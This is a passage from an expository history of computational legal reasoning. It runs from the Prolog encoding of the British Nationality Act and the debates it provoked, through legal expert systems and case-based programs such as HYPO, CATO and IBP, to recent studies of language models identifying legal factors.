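Some provisions depend on whether a person became a citizen "or would have done so but for his having died". The group assumed that the drafters only wanted a shorthand for the usual conditions minus being alive, although the phrase taken literally calls for speculation about the life the person might have led. The group therefore wrote one set of rules for people alive at commencement and another for people who had died earlier but met all the other conditions. This worked, but they called it extremely tedious, since they had to write out everything the drafters had used the phrase to leave out.

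Ministerial discretion was easier to represent. Section 3(4) lets the Secretary of State, in special circumstances, treat a limit of twelve months as six years. The group wrote one rule for the twelve-month limit and another for the six-year limit, which also requires that the Secretary of State decide to allow it. The program does not predict that decision.

The program handled vague phrases such as "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English" as it did "good character", by attaching them to its answer as conditions. The group could have added rules of thumb drawn from past cases but chose not to. Because the vague phrases occur only at the lowest level of detail, the rest of the answer was still useful.

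### Prohibitions as constraints

In *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989), Robert Kowalski returned to the Act's negative provisions. Section 40 lists situations in which the Secretary of State may deprive somebody of citizenship, but subsection (5) forbids this unless the Secretary of State is satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for the person to remain a citizen. Kowalski pointed out that encoding the ban as an ordinary rule, "if the minister deprives somebody of citizenship, the minister is satisfied", would make the program infer the minister's opinion from the minister's act, so the ban would not restrain the minister.

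Kowalski treated the ban as an integrity constraint, a term from databases for a statement that must hold whatever the data. Let A stand for depriving somebody of citizenship and C for being satisfied about the public good. The constraint is

```
not (A and not C)
```

A program can directly check the constraint that A requires C, or the encoder can remove the constraint by adding C to every rule that leads to A, so that "A if B" becomes "A if B and C". Adding C makes the rules easy to run in Prolog. Keeping the constraint separate is closer to the statute, and a breach then shows up as a contradiction.

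Some provisions can't be absorbed this way. Section 44(2) relieves the Secretary of State of any duty to give reasons for discretionary decisions, and section 44(3) preserves the jurisdiction of the courts. Neither adds a condition to any rule about who is a citizen. Kowalski took them as a reason to extend logic programs with explicit constraints.

Section 37(4) provides that nobody has Commonwealth citizenship or the status of a British subject "otherwise than under this Act", so the Act's list of ways to hold either status is complete. Kowalski proposed handling the closed world problem in a similar way, by using negation as failure only for concepts that the encoder has explicitly declared complete. He left the question of whether positive obligations could also become constraints to further research.

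### Philip Leith's attack

Sergot and colleagues made modest claims for their program. They aimed to apply rules mechanically to individual cases and stressed that they had not addressed the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning. They had tried the program on a limited number of real and invented people and never meant to turn it into a working service. They also saw a use for it in testing the consequences of draft legislation, as Layman Allen had suggested in 1957. Home Office officials involved in drafting the Act made a similar observation when the team demonstrated the program in January 1984.

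The group made bolder claims elsewhere. In 1980 Kowalski had responded to a survey of AI researchers by declaring first-order predicate logic the only language suitable for representing information. Philip Leith, a British doctoral student, had dismissed the whole approach in a page or two of his dissertation. An examiner who was keen on Prolog wanted more, and Leith published the additional work in *The Computer Journal* in 1986 as *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*. The dispute reached *The Guardian* the following spring, where Kowalski replied, and the journal distanced itself from the article. Leith recounts these events and repeats his argument in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010).

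Leith's main objection was that there is no agreed core of rules to encode. In his view, lawyers produce the law by arguing against each other. He imagined two lawyers in court, each waving a printout that says his side should win. Barristers whom he later interviewed with John Morison supported part of his view. One said that in licensing cases the courts had defined every word of the statute, and that clients would pay to fight over each one.

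However, barristers mostly see cases that somebody thought worth fighting about, while a passport office deals with many thousands that nobody contests. The interviews are therefore good evidence about litigation but weak evidence that there is no core.

Leith also argued that the group misunderstood the word "if". Logicians have long doubted that the "if" of formal logic matches the ordinary one, and he complained that the programmers never discussed this. The objection has little force where the program's answer is "yes". The program uses a clause only to get from proven conditions to a conclusion, a step that lawyers also accept. A "no" is another matter. As Kowalski acknowledged, negation as failure turns every "if" into "if and only if", whether or not the drafter meant that. (Leith's retrospective also treats a counterfactual as a plain "if ... then", whereas Sergot and colleagues had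 listed counterfactuals among the things their logic could not handle.)

Leith says that Marek Sergot rejected most or all of his criticisms in a 2002 essay. Routen and Bench-Capon (1991), in *Hierarchical formalizations*, replied to similar critics that they knew of nobody who thought legal reasoning was only deduction from a statute. In their view, a program could work out the logical consequences, and what the user did with them was a separate matter.

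They also had a practical argument for encoding the statute itself. One British pension went to people who were over pensionable age (65 for men and 60 for women) on 5 July 1948. An expert asked in August 1978 might have said "men over 95 and women over 90". A program built on that answer would have been wrong within a year, while one that followed the text would have stayed correct.

Routen and Bench-Capon warned against generalizing from the nationality program, whose good performance they attributed to special features of the Act. Work on supplementary benefit, a very different area of law, had shown that the method usually gives only a first approximation to a practical system. A later review by COHUBICOL, based on research in 2022, raised related concerns that the program treats a single act in isolation, contains no case law, and leaves users to interpret vague terms, although only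 courts and tribunals can do so authoritatively.

### Who was "settled"?

Sergot and colleagues counted the parents' place of settlement among the "concrete, easily understood concepts" on which citizenship mainly depends. Section 50 of the Act defines a parent as settled if he or she is ordinarily resident in the UK and the immigration laws do not restrict how long he or she may remain.

EU law let citizens of other European Community countries live in Britain for as long as they worked there, and set no date by which they had to leave. But the right could end if they stopped working, and it's debatable whether that is a restriction on the *period* or only a condition of staying. Garden Court Chambers' *Recognising British citizens* (2024) recounts that from 1983 the Home Office did not consider it a restriction, so these parents were settled and their children British. Under regulations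 that took effect on 2 October 2000, such parents no longer counted as free of restriction.

Antoine Roehrig was born in the UK 18 days later to a French mother who was working there. He claimed to be British from birth and pointed out that the Home Office had once read section 1(1) as he did. According to Landmark Chambers' *Does a child born in the UK to an EU national*, the government answered that its understanding had changed after decisions of the EU's Court of Justice. The High Court dismissed his claim in January 2023. Khan's *Court of Appeal disapproves of Tribunal's decision in Capparelli* reports that the Court of Appeal agreed in March 2024 that his mother had not been settled. The Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal that July.

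The government now argued that a right to reside short of permanent residence had never been free of restriction, even before the 2000 regulations. This cast doubt on the citizenship of everyone born since 1983 to parents with only that right. Long-standing official practice couldn't make them citizens, because citizenship from birth depends on the statute. In March 2023 the Home Office paused first passports for this group. Parliament restored the old position that June with the *British Nationality (Regularisation of Past Practice) Act 2023*, which inserted a provision that is "treated as always having had effect". In its factsheet, *British Nationality (Regularisation of Past Practice) Act* (2023), the Home Office describes this as confirming the status of existing citizens rather than creating new ones.

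Suppose Claire was born in Leeds in 1995 to a French nurse who worked there, and her father was neither British nor settled. The 1983 program would prompt the user to say whether her mother was subject to a restriction on how long she could stay. In 1996, a user who followed Home Office practice would have typed "no", and the program would have concluded that Claire was British. In April 2023, a lawyer who followed the High Court's reasoning would have typed "yes", and the program would not have reached that conclusion. Since 29 June 2023, the law has treated Claire as British from birth. The wording of section 1(1) stayed the same throughout, and nobody disputed where her mother lived or worked.

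So "settled" was less concrete than it looked. The difficulty lay in how British law fitted together with the law of the European Community, which Britain had joined in 1973, eight years before the Act, and not in an unforeseen invention or a vague word like "tall". The objection to treating one act in isolation is right in this case. Leith's broader claim gets less support, since the litigation did not affect children with a British parent.

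The 2023 repair is easy to encode for Great Britain and Northern Ireland:

```
x is free of any restriction on the period of stay on date y
    if x exercises a free movement right on date y
    and y is from 1 January 1983 to 1 October 2000
```

Claire's mother must still have been ordinarily resident. With this rule the program gives the right answer about 1995, but it can't explain why the Home Office would have held up Claire's first passport in April 2023. The program records when people were born, married or died, but it would also need to record when each rule became law, because this one was introduced in 2023 and backdated to 1983.

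## Legal expert systems: what was built and why most disappeared, 1980 to 2010

In 1996 an immigration adviser could have told Claire's mother that the Home Office treated working parents from other EU countries as settled. The adviser would have learned this from handling applications rather than from reading the Act. An expert system is a program whose rules record such specialist knowledge. Its builder interviews the specialist, turns the answers into if-then rules and enters them in a shell, a ready-made program that displays questions for the user and applies the rules to the answers.

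In the town that rents out garden plots, the builder would interview the clerk who has sent out the bills for twenty years. She might explain that she ignores money from relatives if it paid for a one-off repair. This exception is not in the fee rule, but it settles Anna's case, which the encoded rule could not do.

Bench-Capon (1989), in *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems*, compared legal know-how with a car mechanic's. An experienced mechanic tells a novice to try the headlights if a car won't start, because if they don't work either, the battery is probably flat. The tip works even if the mechanic doesn't know why. A legal decision, however, needs an acceptable argument behind it, so every rule in a legal expert system must ultimately rest on a statute or a past case. Immigration officers may get good at guessing nationality from accent and dress, but nobody could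 decide a citizenship case that way, however often the guesses were right.

### What the builders made

LDS, a program from the RAND research institute in California, did not have to meet this requirement because it modelled what people do in a dispute rather than what the law requires. Waterman and Peterson's *Rule-Based Models of Legal Expertise* (1980) explains that it contained an expert's knowledge of product liability, the law on harm from defective goods. Litigators described how they worked at each stage of a case. The program used the conclusion of one resulting rule as a condition of the next to work out whether a case would settle and for how much.

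In *Models of Legal Decisionmaking*, Waterman and Peterson (1981) used LDS to study how changes in legal doctrine affect settlements, and proposed testing the model against real ones. In *Evaluating Civil Claims* (1985), they still presented it mainly as a way to understand how lawyers and insurance adjusters value claims.

Philip Capper and Richard Susskind built the Latent Damage System (1988) for practising lawyers. Latent damage is damage that nobody notices at first, such as a crack in the foundations of a house, and an Act of 1986 sets time limits for suing over it. The Act is short but dense, and few lawyers ever needed it. Capper had co-written the first book about the Act, and he supplied the system's rules, which came mostly from case law. The program takes lawyers who already know the law of negligence through the relevant rules and leaves the difficult legal judgements to them.

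Susskind, who helped build the program, estimated that a competent lawyer would need five to ten hours to understand the Act but only five to ten minutes to solve a problem with the program. His estimate did not come from a trial. Bench-Capon reports that the output sometimes surprised Capper, the expert whose rules the program used, but that Capper decided on reflection that the program was right.

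The system is also relevant to the dispute over whether legal programs need a deontic logic. Susskind had written in 1987 that the need for one "would seem beyond dispute", yet the shell he and Capper used offered only propositional logic. Bench-Capon's explanation was that someone applying settled law can take whatever it requires as given, and has to reason about norms only when the law is unclear or its principles conflict.

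Welfare offices had many more potential users. In the mid-1980s, British clerks without legal training assessed claims for Supplementary Benefit, a payment for people whose resources did not cover their needs. The law ran to some 600 pages, and the clerks relied on an official handbook of similar length, the S-Manual. *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*, by Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues, describes a government-funded project to build two programs, one for these clerks that started from the S-Manual and one for claimants that started from advice workers' handbooks.

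This spared them many interviews, but the department amended the S-Manual and the legislation separately, with no guarantee that the two agreed. In April 1986 the Imperial College group, which took part in the project, therefore began encoding the legislation directly, hoping that both programs could share the result. Two years later the government replaced Supplementary Benefit with Income Support.

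The same department's Retirement Pension Forecast and Advice System did go into daily use. Clerks used it to answer letters from people asking what state pension to expect. The answer depended on each person's jobs, contributions, marriages, children and time abroad, and a married woman could sometimes use her husband's contribution record instead of her own. Working by hand, the clerks had been slow and had overlooked rules that rarely applied, although they could easily decide whether a rule applied once they thought of it.

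The program left out people who had worked abroad, since a clerk could easily spot them and process their cases by hand. It handled more than 300,000 cases a year. According to Bench-Capon, it paid back its development cost in less than a year, although the savings were only a few pounds per case.

James Popple, a doctoral student at the Australian National University, argued in *Legal Expert Systems* (1990) that rules alone were inadequate. In 1993 he released SHYSTER, which works from past cases. A legal expert first lists the leading cases in an area and the attributes that matter in them. The user then describes a new case. SHYSTER calculates how much the new case differs from each listed case, predicts the same outcome as in the most similar one, and writes a report on the similarities and differences.

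Popple kept the design simple. Many lawyers do good work without knowing much legal theory, so he saw no need to give a program a complex model of legal reasoning. He tested SHYSTER on four topics in Australian law, including what it means to "authorise" a breach of copyright, which the Copyright Act does not define. Given the facts of a British dispute over Amstrad's cassette recorders, SHYSTER reached the same result as the House of Lords, that Amstrad had not authorised its customers' illegal copying.

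The program was free, but it never got beyond version 1.0, and its users needed legal expertise. In 2003 Thomas O'Callaghan, a student at the same university, linked it to a rule-based program, so that the combined system could apply a statute's rules and use past cases to help interpret its undefined terms.

### Why most of them disappeared

By 2000 most researchers had dropped the term "legal expert system" in favour of "decision support system", according to Leith, and by 2010 most firms that had sold such systems seemed to have stopped. Leith, who had attacked the nationality program in 1986, believes the systems never succeeded. The pension program is a clear counterexample, if its developers' figures are roughly right. But it is one of dozens, and most of the others were never used outside the laboratory or found few users.

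One reason most of these systems disappeared was the work of writing and updating their rules. Bench-Capon and colleagues admitted that nobody had a clear idea of how long a large encoding takes or how to maintain one. Greenleaf (2017), in *Technology and the Professions*, adds that professionals need a great deal of time to write down what they know and often don't want to give it away. He had himself sold expert systems on copyright and privacy law on floppy discs. Since 1995 he has worked mainly on free online access to statutes and judgments, which doesn't require interviewing experts.

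An expert system could be viable despite high costs if it was used often enough. The pensions department could spread the costs over 300,000 cases a year, but a program about latent damage had to recover them from the few lawyers who encountered such cases. The rarity of these cases made the program more useful to each lawyer but kept its market small.

More money would not have helped users who could not classify their own facts. For example, a late claim for benefit succeeded only if the claimant had "good cause" for the delay. Past decisions had established that illness at home was good cause, unless the claimant lived with somebody who could reasonably be expected to send in the claim. Bench-Capon supposes that the decisions expect this of a twelve-year-old but not of a three-year-old. The rules then give no answer for a sick mother who lives with a six-year-old. An experienced official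 can make a reasoned decision, but the mother can only guess what it will be. The builders of the Latent Damage System avoided this problem by designing it for lawyers, which excluded the people who would have gained most from cheap legal advice.

Leith also argues that fear of liability deterred firms from selling advice programs to the public. He gives no example of a lawsuit or a withdrawn product, and publishers of tax software have sold to the public for decades despite a similar risk. Liability probably deterred some sellers, but it can't explain much on its own.

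The evidence for a lack of demand is better, at least among lawyers and judges. David Bainbridge designed CASE, a program to take magistrates through the rules on sentencing so that they would not have to remember them all. It never got past the demonstration stage. Leith doubts that technical law was the difficult part of a magistrate's job, or that magistrates wanted a program to structure their decisions. The barristers he interviewed valued knowledge of procedure more than knowledge of the rules, and one of them thought that almost every case depended on the judge. Law firms also lacked a method for evaluating expert systems, which *W(h)ither AI and Law?*, a conference report from the Society for Computers and Law, describes as a fundamental obstacle.

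In Britain, public money made up for the lack of customers for a while. The Alvey Programme, which funded the Supplementary Benefit project, spent £200 million on computing research, and industry added almost as much. Leith thinks academics proposed whatever Alvey would pay for. That would explain why so many British prototypes appeared at once and why few led to products, but it would not explain what happened in Australia or the United States.

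Leith largely blames the failure of legal expert systems on a mistaken theory of law. British law schools, following Hart, had taught that most law is a core of agreed rules, which made expert systems look easy. But if the theory were simply wrong, the pension program should have failed too, and it did not. The clerks who used it, like passport officials, mostly handled cases that nobody contested. Changing the theory did not guarantee success either, since Popple's SHYSTER abandoned the purely rule-based approach but remained a research program.

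Susskind doesn't accept that the idea failed. He defines expert systems by their purpose, making scarce legal expertise more widely available, rather than by their technology. On this view, online advice and document-drafting tools provide the kind of help he had in mind in the 1980s. Leith regarded a similar tool, the online questionnaire of the British health service NHS Direct, as only a decision tree, a technique much older than expert systems.

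They disagree partly about what to call these tools and partly about how much the tools have achieved. Greenleaf's experience supports a more cautious view of their achievements than Susskind's. In 2017 he found that programs that apply expertise to individual cases had changed most professions much less than online access to information had.

### What survived

Governments kept using rule engines, programs that apply a large set of rules to one person's data. The Australian firm SoftLaw developed software that turned legislation and policy documents into executable rules. According to Arowana, an investor in the business, new owners took over SoftLaw in 2004 and renamed it RuleBurst in 2005. In 2007 RuleBurst acquired Haley, an American competitor, and took its name. Oracle bought the company in 2008, and the original investors got back 13.8 times their money.

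Washington Technology's *Oracle to buy RuleBurst* (2008) reports that Oracle wanted RuleBurst's software mainly for social services agencies. The software became Oracle Policy Automation, which Encyclopedia.pub describes as designed particularly to calculate benefit entitlements and payment amounts. Its users, like the Imperial College group, start from written law and policy, so they don't have to reconstruct an expert's private know-how.

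Tax-return software survived in the consumer market. Tax law has many rates and thresholds that change almost every year, and publishers sell a new edition each year, so customers pay for the updates. Users also often have little to sort into legal categories themselves. An American employer, for example, sends each employee a form that already labels their wages. The software gives less help to a self-employed designer who wonders whether a trip to Lisbon was business or a holiday.

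Pensions, benefits and income tax produce large numbers of similar cases, and most of their rules concern dates and amounts. Existing records supply many of the facts. A government department or a publisher also has a lasting reason to pay for maintaining a system, which a doctoral student or a research project usually lacks. Bench-Capon expected companies to find similar uses, because clerks who check expenses or loan applications apply internal rules much as officials apply benefit rules. By 2008, according to InformationWeek's *Oracle Acquiring Haley To Bolster Government Contracts*, Haley's customers included banks and insurers as well as governments.

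A wrong rule also does more harm when it is applied to many cases, as Australia's Robodebt scheme later showed, and users can mistake unusual cases for routine ones. The pension clerks could easily identify people who had worked abroad, but Bench-Capon warned that users in other areas may need some expertise of their own to recognize an unusual case.

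## Vague legal concepts and reasoning from past cases, from the 1980s

The rules on "good cause" gave no answer for a sick mother who lives with a six-year-old, because no past decision covered her. Critics of formalization expect every rule to run into such a case sooner or later. Their argument has three premises:

- The general terms in legal rules have open texture, so nobody can settle in advance how they apply to every case.
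- Defining a term doesn't help, because the definition contains other terms that are just as open.
- Even when a case plainly fits the words of a rule, the purpose of the rule may call for a different result.

If all three are true, no encoding can settle every case beforehand, however carefully somebody writes it.

### The argument from open texture

The claim about general terms is true even of words that seem settled, as "mother" did before egg donation. But it doesn't establish how often doubts arise in practice. The British pension program worked well in daily use even though "child" and "marriage" are open terms too. Such terms cause more trouble in other areas of law. McCarty (1980), in *Some Requirements for a Computer-Based Legal Consultant*, called it a commonplace among lawyers that the most important legal rules have an open texture, with boundaries that change as people apply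 them.

The claim about definitions is only partly true. In the garden-plot rule, excluding gifts from income only moves the doubt to the word "gift", but the income limit removes more doubt than it creates. A definition helps if its terms are easier to apply than the term they replace.

McCarty argued that corporate tax law is easier for a computer to handle than assault or simple contracts. First-year law students find those subjects easy because they draw on ordinary human experience, which is also what makes them hard for a computer. Corporate tax law is hard for most lawyers, but it deals with things that the law itself created. A share, for example, is a bundle of rights to a company's earnings, assets and control. Someone encoding the law can describe these rights without describing how people quarrel, bargain or get hurt.

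The claim about purposes comes from Lon Fuller's 1958 reply to Hart. Besides the memorial truck, Fuller imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger waiting for a late train falls asleep sitting upright on a bench. Another man settles down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger has broken the law as written, yet the other man is presumably the kind of person it was meant to keep out. Fuller concluded that nobody can interpret a rule by working out the meaning of its words one at a time.

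Most people would let the passenger go. But they see the difficulty only because they already know that he is asleep, so the word "sleep" does have a meaning apart from the rule's purpose. The example is better evidence that rules need exceptions than that words have no core meaning. It is still a problem for anyone encoding the rule, because a program given only the fact that a man was asleep in a station will conclude that he broke the law, and nothing in its input shows that the case is unusual.

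The argument therefore succeeds against attempts to settle every case in advance, but it doesn't rule out programs that identify doubtful cases or help people argue about them. Researchers tried to build both kinds.

### When is a stock dividend income?

Thorne McCarty, a law professor, chose corporate tax for his program TAXMAN. Corporate reorganizations can be tax-free if the transactions fit a pattern in the statute. The first version of TAXMAN described who owned which shares and who transferred what to whom, and checked whether the description matched such a pattern, which McCarty called a logical template.

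Templates were less useful for the concept of income. Standard Oil of California gave its shareholders one new share for every two they held, so Myrtle Macomber, who had 2,200 shares, received another 1,100. She got no cash and owned the same fraction of the company as before. In *Eisner v. Macomber* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court decided five to four that the new shares were not income.

In McCarty's theory, a lawyer argues about such a concept by starting from a clear example, the prototype, and changing it step by step until it resembles the disputed case. McCarty called these changes deformations. Justice Brandeis, who dissented, could start from a cash dividend, which is clearly income, and replace the cash with bonds, then preferred stock, and finally ordinary shares like Macomber's. Justice Pitney, for the majority, could start from shares that have merely gone up in value, a gain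 that is not income until the owner sells them, and then split the same holding into more shares, which changes little. Both arguments end with Macomber's shares, and the judges had to choose between them.

McCarty's theory describes legal argument better than a list of necessary conditions does, but it proved hard to program. The programming languages of the time were not expressive enough, and McCarty had not precisely defined what a prototype was. He implemented the theory only in the 1990s, in a Prolog program that reconstructed the two justices' arguments in *Eisner v. Macomber*. Because that case was his main example when he developed the theory, the program is weak evidence that the theory works for other concepts.

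### Gardner's easy and hard questions

Anne Gardner chose to work in one of the areas that McCarty had advised against. *The Design of a Legal Analysis Program* (Gardner, 1983) outlines a program that separates the questions it can resolve from those that competent lawyers could argue either way. She described the finished version in a 1987 book.

The program analysed law-school exam questions about how people make contracts. It treated a negotiation as a series of states, such as "no legal relations", "offer pending" and "contract", with conditions for moving from one to the next. Moving from "no legal relations" to "offer pending" required nine conditions. In one question, a buyer sends a telegram saying he has customers for salt and asking whether the seller will supply a carload. The telegram might be an offer, which the seller can accept, or only an inquiry.

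To classify the telegram, the program first tried its rules, some of which expressed common sense, and then looked at stored examples. Roughly, a question was easy if the rules gave an answer and no example contradicted it, or if the rules gave none but all the relevant examples agreed. Otherwise the question was hard, and the program followed each possible answer separately to produce a tree of results, much as the nationality program attached the condition "if he is of good character" to its conclusion.

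This method could detect a doubt only if someone had stored the knowledge that raises it. Given Fuller's passenger, a program of this kind would find that he was asleep, then look for an example that supported the opposite answer. If nobody had included one, it would classify the question as easy. Gardner's examples were also general patterns of facts, not cases that courts had decided.

### Arguing from precedents with HYPO

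Because courts follow earlier decisions, lawyers spend much of their time arguing about which past cases are similar to a new one. Similar facts are a poor guide. In *HYPO's Legacy*, Bench-Capon mentions a line of cases in which judges treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly like a car, because all of them were dangerous without looking it.

Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed HYPO at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s. *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2005) describes it as the first legal program to reason from actual precedents. HYPO dealt with trade secrets. A company that sues over a stolen secret generally has to show that the information was valuable, that the company tried to keep it secret, and that the defendant got or used it wrongfully.

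HYPO compared cases along 13 dimensions, which are aspects of a case that can favour one side more or less strongly. One was the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff had disclosed the information. The plaintiff's position is strong with no disclosures and weakens with each one. Another dimension ranked security measures on an eight-point scale. Some dimensions had only a single point. For example, a bribe helps the plaintiff, but its absence doesn't help the defendant. The program contained 33 cases, far too few for statistics, so it looked for the best arguments on each side.

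Each argument had three steps. In a Massachusetts case of 1979, USM, a maker of rivets, sued its competitor Marson.

1. **USM cites a case.** HYPO looked for a precedent that shared as many dimensions as possible with the dispute and that the plaintiff had won. It chose *Space Aero v. Darling*, which shared three.
2. **Marson responds.** USM had disclosed information to outsiders and Space Aero had not, so the earlier case was stronger. Marson can also cite two counterexamples, *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries*, which the defendants won.
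3. **USM rebuts.** It can distinguish the counterexamples in the same way, or show that its weakness is not fatal by citing a plaintiff that disclosed more and still won. *Data General v. Digital Computer Controls* is such a case.

*Automated Systems* shared only two dimensions with the dispute, but HYPO did not rank it below *Space Aero*. HYPO counted one precedent as closer than another only if it shared with the dispute every dimension that the other did, and at least one more. This rule required no judgment about how much each dimension weighs, which is often what the parties disagree about.

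Marson would have an answer to *Data General* as well, because the outsiders in that case had to keep the information confidential. HYPO laid out such points for a lawyer without choosing a winner. (The real court sided with USM.)

Rissland and David Skalak later applied the approach to statutes. Their program CABARET covered the American tax deduction for a home office. If a taxpayer met all but one of a rule's conditions, the program used precedents to construct an argument that the remaining condition was met after all, or that it wasn't necessary.

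### From dimensions to factors

After Ashley moved to Pittsburgh, he and his student Vincent Aleven built CATO to teach law students how to argue from cases. They replaced dimensions with 26 factors, which are typical patterns of facts that are either present or absent and always favour the same side. For example, "Plaintiff adopted security measures" favours the plaintiff, and "the information could be learned by reverse engineering" favours the defendant.

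Factors make cases simple to compare. If the plaintiff won the precedent, the defendant can distinguish it by pointing to a factor for the plaintiff that the new case lacks, or to a factor for the defendant that only the new case has. CATO also organized its factors in a hierarchy under broader concerns, which helped students play down a distinction. For example, if the defendant in the precedent signed a nondisclosure agreement and the new defendant did not, the plaintiff can reply that the new defendant knew the information was confidential, which also supports the existence of a confidential relationship. In a controlled experiment that Rissland and colleagues describe, CATO taught the basic skills as well as an accomplished human instructor.

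HYPO could distinguish one disclosure to outsiders from a thousand, but CATO's simpler scheme had a single factor for all such disclosures. Bench-Capon points out that in CATO the analyst decides where a dimension stops favouring one side and starts favouring the other, so the parties can no longer argue about that point.

Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley then used the factors to predict who would win. Their program, IBP (Issue-Based Prediction), combined them with a rule:

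```
the defendant misappropriated a trade secret
    if the information was valuable
    and the plaintiff tried to keep it secret
    and the defendant obtained it by improper means
        or used it in breach of a confidential relationship
```

IBP sorted the factors by issue. When the factors for an issue conflicted, it searched for past cases with the same factors, formed a hypothesis about which side should win and tried to explain away any counterexamples. It then applied the rule to the results.

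The test used 184 cases: the 148 from CATO and 36 that the researchers analysed for the purpose. IBP predicted 91.8% correctly and abstained once. The researchers also tested versions of HYPO and CATO, the rule without the past cases, and several machine-learning programs, the best of which predicted 88% correctly. HYPO predicted only about 68% correctly, mainly because it abstained 50 times. It was right about 93% of the time when it answered, so IBP did better than HYPO because IBP answered nearly every case.

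These are good results for such a small collection, but people had already read the cases and assigned the factors. They worked from published opinions, which judges write to explain their decisions and in which they tend to emphasize the facts that support them. A lawyer who wants a prediction before trial would have to assign the factors without a published opinion.

### When does a precedent bind?

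HYPO and CATO could show that a precedent supports one side, but a judge also needs to know whether it leaves any choice. The philosopher John Horty gave a formal answer, drawing on both programs. In the simpler version, the result model, a precedent binds only cases that are at least as strong for the side that won:

```
P,  D     factors for the plaintiff and the defendant in a precedent
          that the plaintiff won
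P', D'    the same for the new case

the plaintiff must win the new case
    if every factor in P is also in P'
    and every factor in D' is also in D
```

Suppose a paint maker sued a former employee over a formula and won. The employee had signed a nondisclosure agreement and the company had taken security measures, but the company had also disclosed the formula to outsiders. A company in a later case with the same factors must also win, and so must one whose former employee also took a bribe. If the formula in the later case could be reverse-engineered, that is a new factor for the defendant, and the court is free to decide either way.

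Horty's other version, the reason model, allows for the possibility that the court did not need every factor in the winner's favour. Suppose the court gave the nondisclosure agreement as its reason. The decision then shows that the agreement alone outweighs the disclosure to outsiders, and the precedent binds more cases:

| Factors in the later case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| agreement, security measures, bribe; disclosure | plaintiff must win | plaintiff must win |
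| agreement; disclosure | open | plaintiff must win |
| agreement, security measures; disclosure, reverse-engineerable | open | open |
| security measures; disclosure | open | open |

In the third case the court may still find for the defendant, but it would contradict the precedent if it held that the disclosure alone outweighs the agreement. It can stay consistent with the precedent by relying on the fact that anyone could reverse-engineer the formula. Its decision will then bind later courts too.

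The model explains how judges can follow precedent and still make new law. It assumes that adding a factor that favors one side never weakens that side's case, but Bench-Capon notes that this may not hold in general. Horty also doesn't say how to find the court's reason. Lawyers look for it in the text of the judgment, and they often disagree.

Most combinations of factors will also remain unsettled. CATO has 13 factors for each side, so each side has 2¹³ = 8,192 possible sets, and there are about 67 million ways to pair a set from one side with a set from the other. Courts have probably never decided enough cases to settle every pairing. Precedents can also require opposite outcomes in the same case. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) resolves such conflicts using the dates of the decisions and the rank of the courts.

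For open cases, other researchers returned to Fuller's concern with purpose. Carole Hafner and Donald Berman had criticized case-based programs for leaving out the law's purposes. Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor responded with a model that infers from past decisions which values the courts preferred and applies those preferences to new cases, although a person must still specify which value each factor serves.

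### Who assigns the factors?

Sunstein (2001) argued in *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* that computers cannot reason by analogy because they cannot identify the principle that links or separates cases. This fairly describes HYPO and CATO. Their builders read the cases and decided which features mattered, and the programs compared the cases on those features. In CATO, people also decided whether each factor was present in each case.

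In *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases*, Brüninghaus and Ashley attributed the slow spread of these systems to the labor of representing cases by hand. Their program SMILE was designed to find the factors automatically in short case summaries. Ashley and Brüninghaus (2009), in *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes*, combined it with IBP. According to Bench-Capon, the combined system's accuracy was much closer to 70% than to the 92% that IBP achieved with factors assigned by people.

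Language models made the task look easier. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT-3.5 suggested factors for sentences from court opinions on drug searches during traffic stops. The suggestions saved time, but human annotators made the final decision. Models also do well when a judgment states the answer. In *The Judge Variable* (2025), a model extracted the outcomes of custody appeals about as accurately as human experts, but a factor usually takes more judgement to identify than an outcome.

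Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested how well language models compare cases once the factors have been assigned. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, CATO's hierarchy and pairs of invented cases with four factors each. The models were good at listing the differences that could serve as distinctions. When they had to find every distinction that the other side could not play down, they gave the complete correct answer only 11% to 34% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the comparison follows fixed rules, so an ordinary program can do it, and the researchers used one to work out the correct answers. A language model would be more useful for assigning the factors.

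Zhang and Ashley came closer to that task in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026). They had a language model write almost 8,000 short passages about trade-secret disputes, most of them illustrating one of CATO's 26 factors. A second model labelled the passages, and a third settled disagreements. A human check of 220 passages confirmed the labels on 217.

The researchers had discarded every passage in which the models failed to confirm the intended factor, so the sample behind this high rate contained few hard cases. The result shows that models can label clear examples written for the purpose.

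In the main experiment, three small models only read the passages, and Zhang and Ashley trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For every factor, these classifiers almost perfectly separated the passages that contained it from those that did not. So did a classifier that used only words and pairs of words, which suggests that the passages were easy to tell apart by their wording. In one model, the internal feature that best indicated that information *could* be reverse-engineered was also the best indicator that the defendant *had* reverse-engineered it. CATO treats these as separate factors, and a defendant who could have taken a product apart but bribed an employee instead is in a much worse position than one who took it apart.

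Zhang and Ashley say the next step is to use full judicial opinions and case files. One of their passages, labeled "no security measures", describes a company that keeps its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. In a real lawsuit, the company might reply that every employee with access had signed a nondisclosure agreement, a measure at the strongest end of HYPO's security scale. Someone would then have to decide which factor applies.

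## Rules with exceptions and competing arguments, from 1987

HYPO set out the best arguments for each side of a trade-secret case and left the choice to a lawyer. Statutes produce competing arguments too, because exceptions conflict with general rules and several authorities may regulate the same thing. Since the late 1980s, logicians have tried to calculate which of these arguments withstand their counterarguments.

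Suppose Nora makes apple brandy and wants a licence for a market stall 80 metres from a school. Three rules bear on her application:

- **r1**, a town bylaw of 2008: a trader who pays the fee gets a licence.
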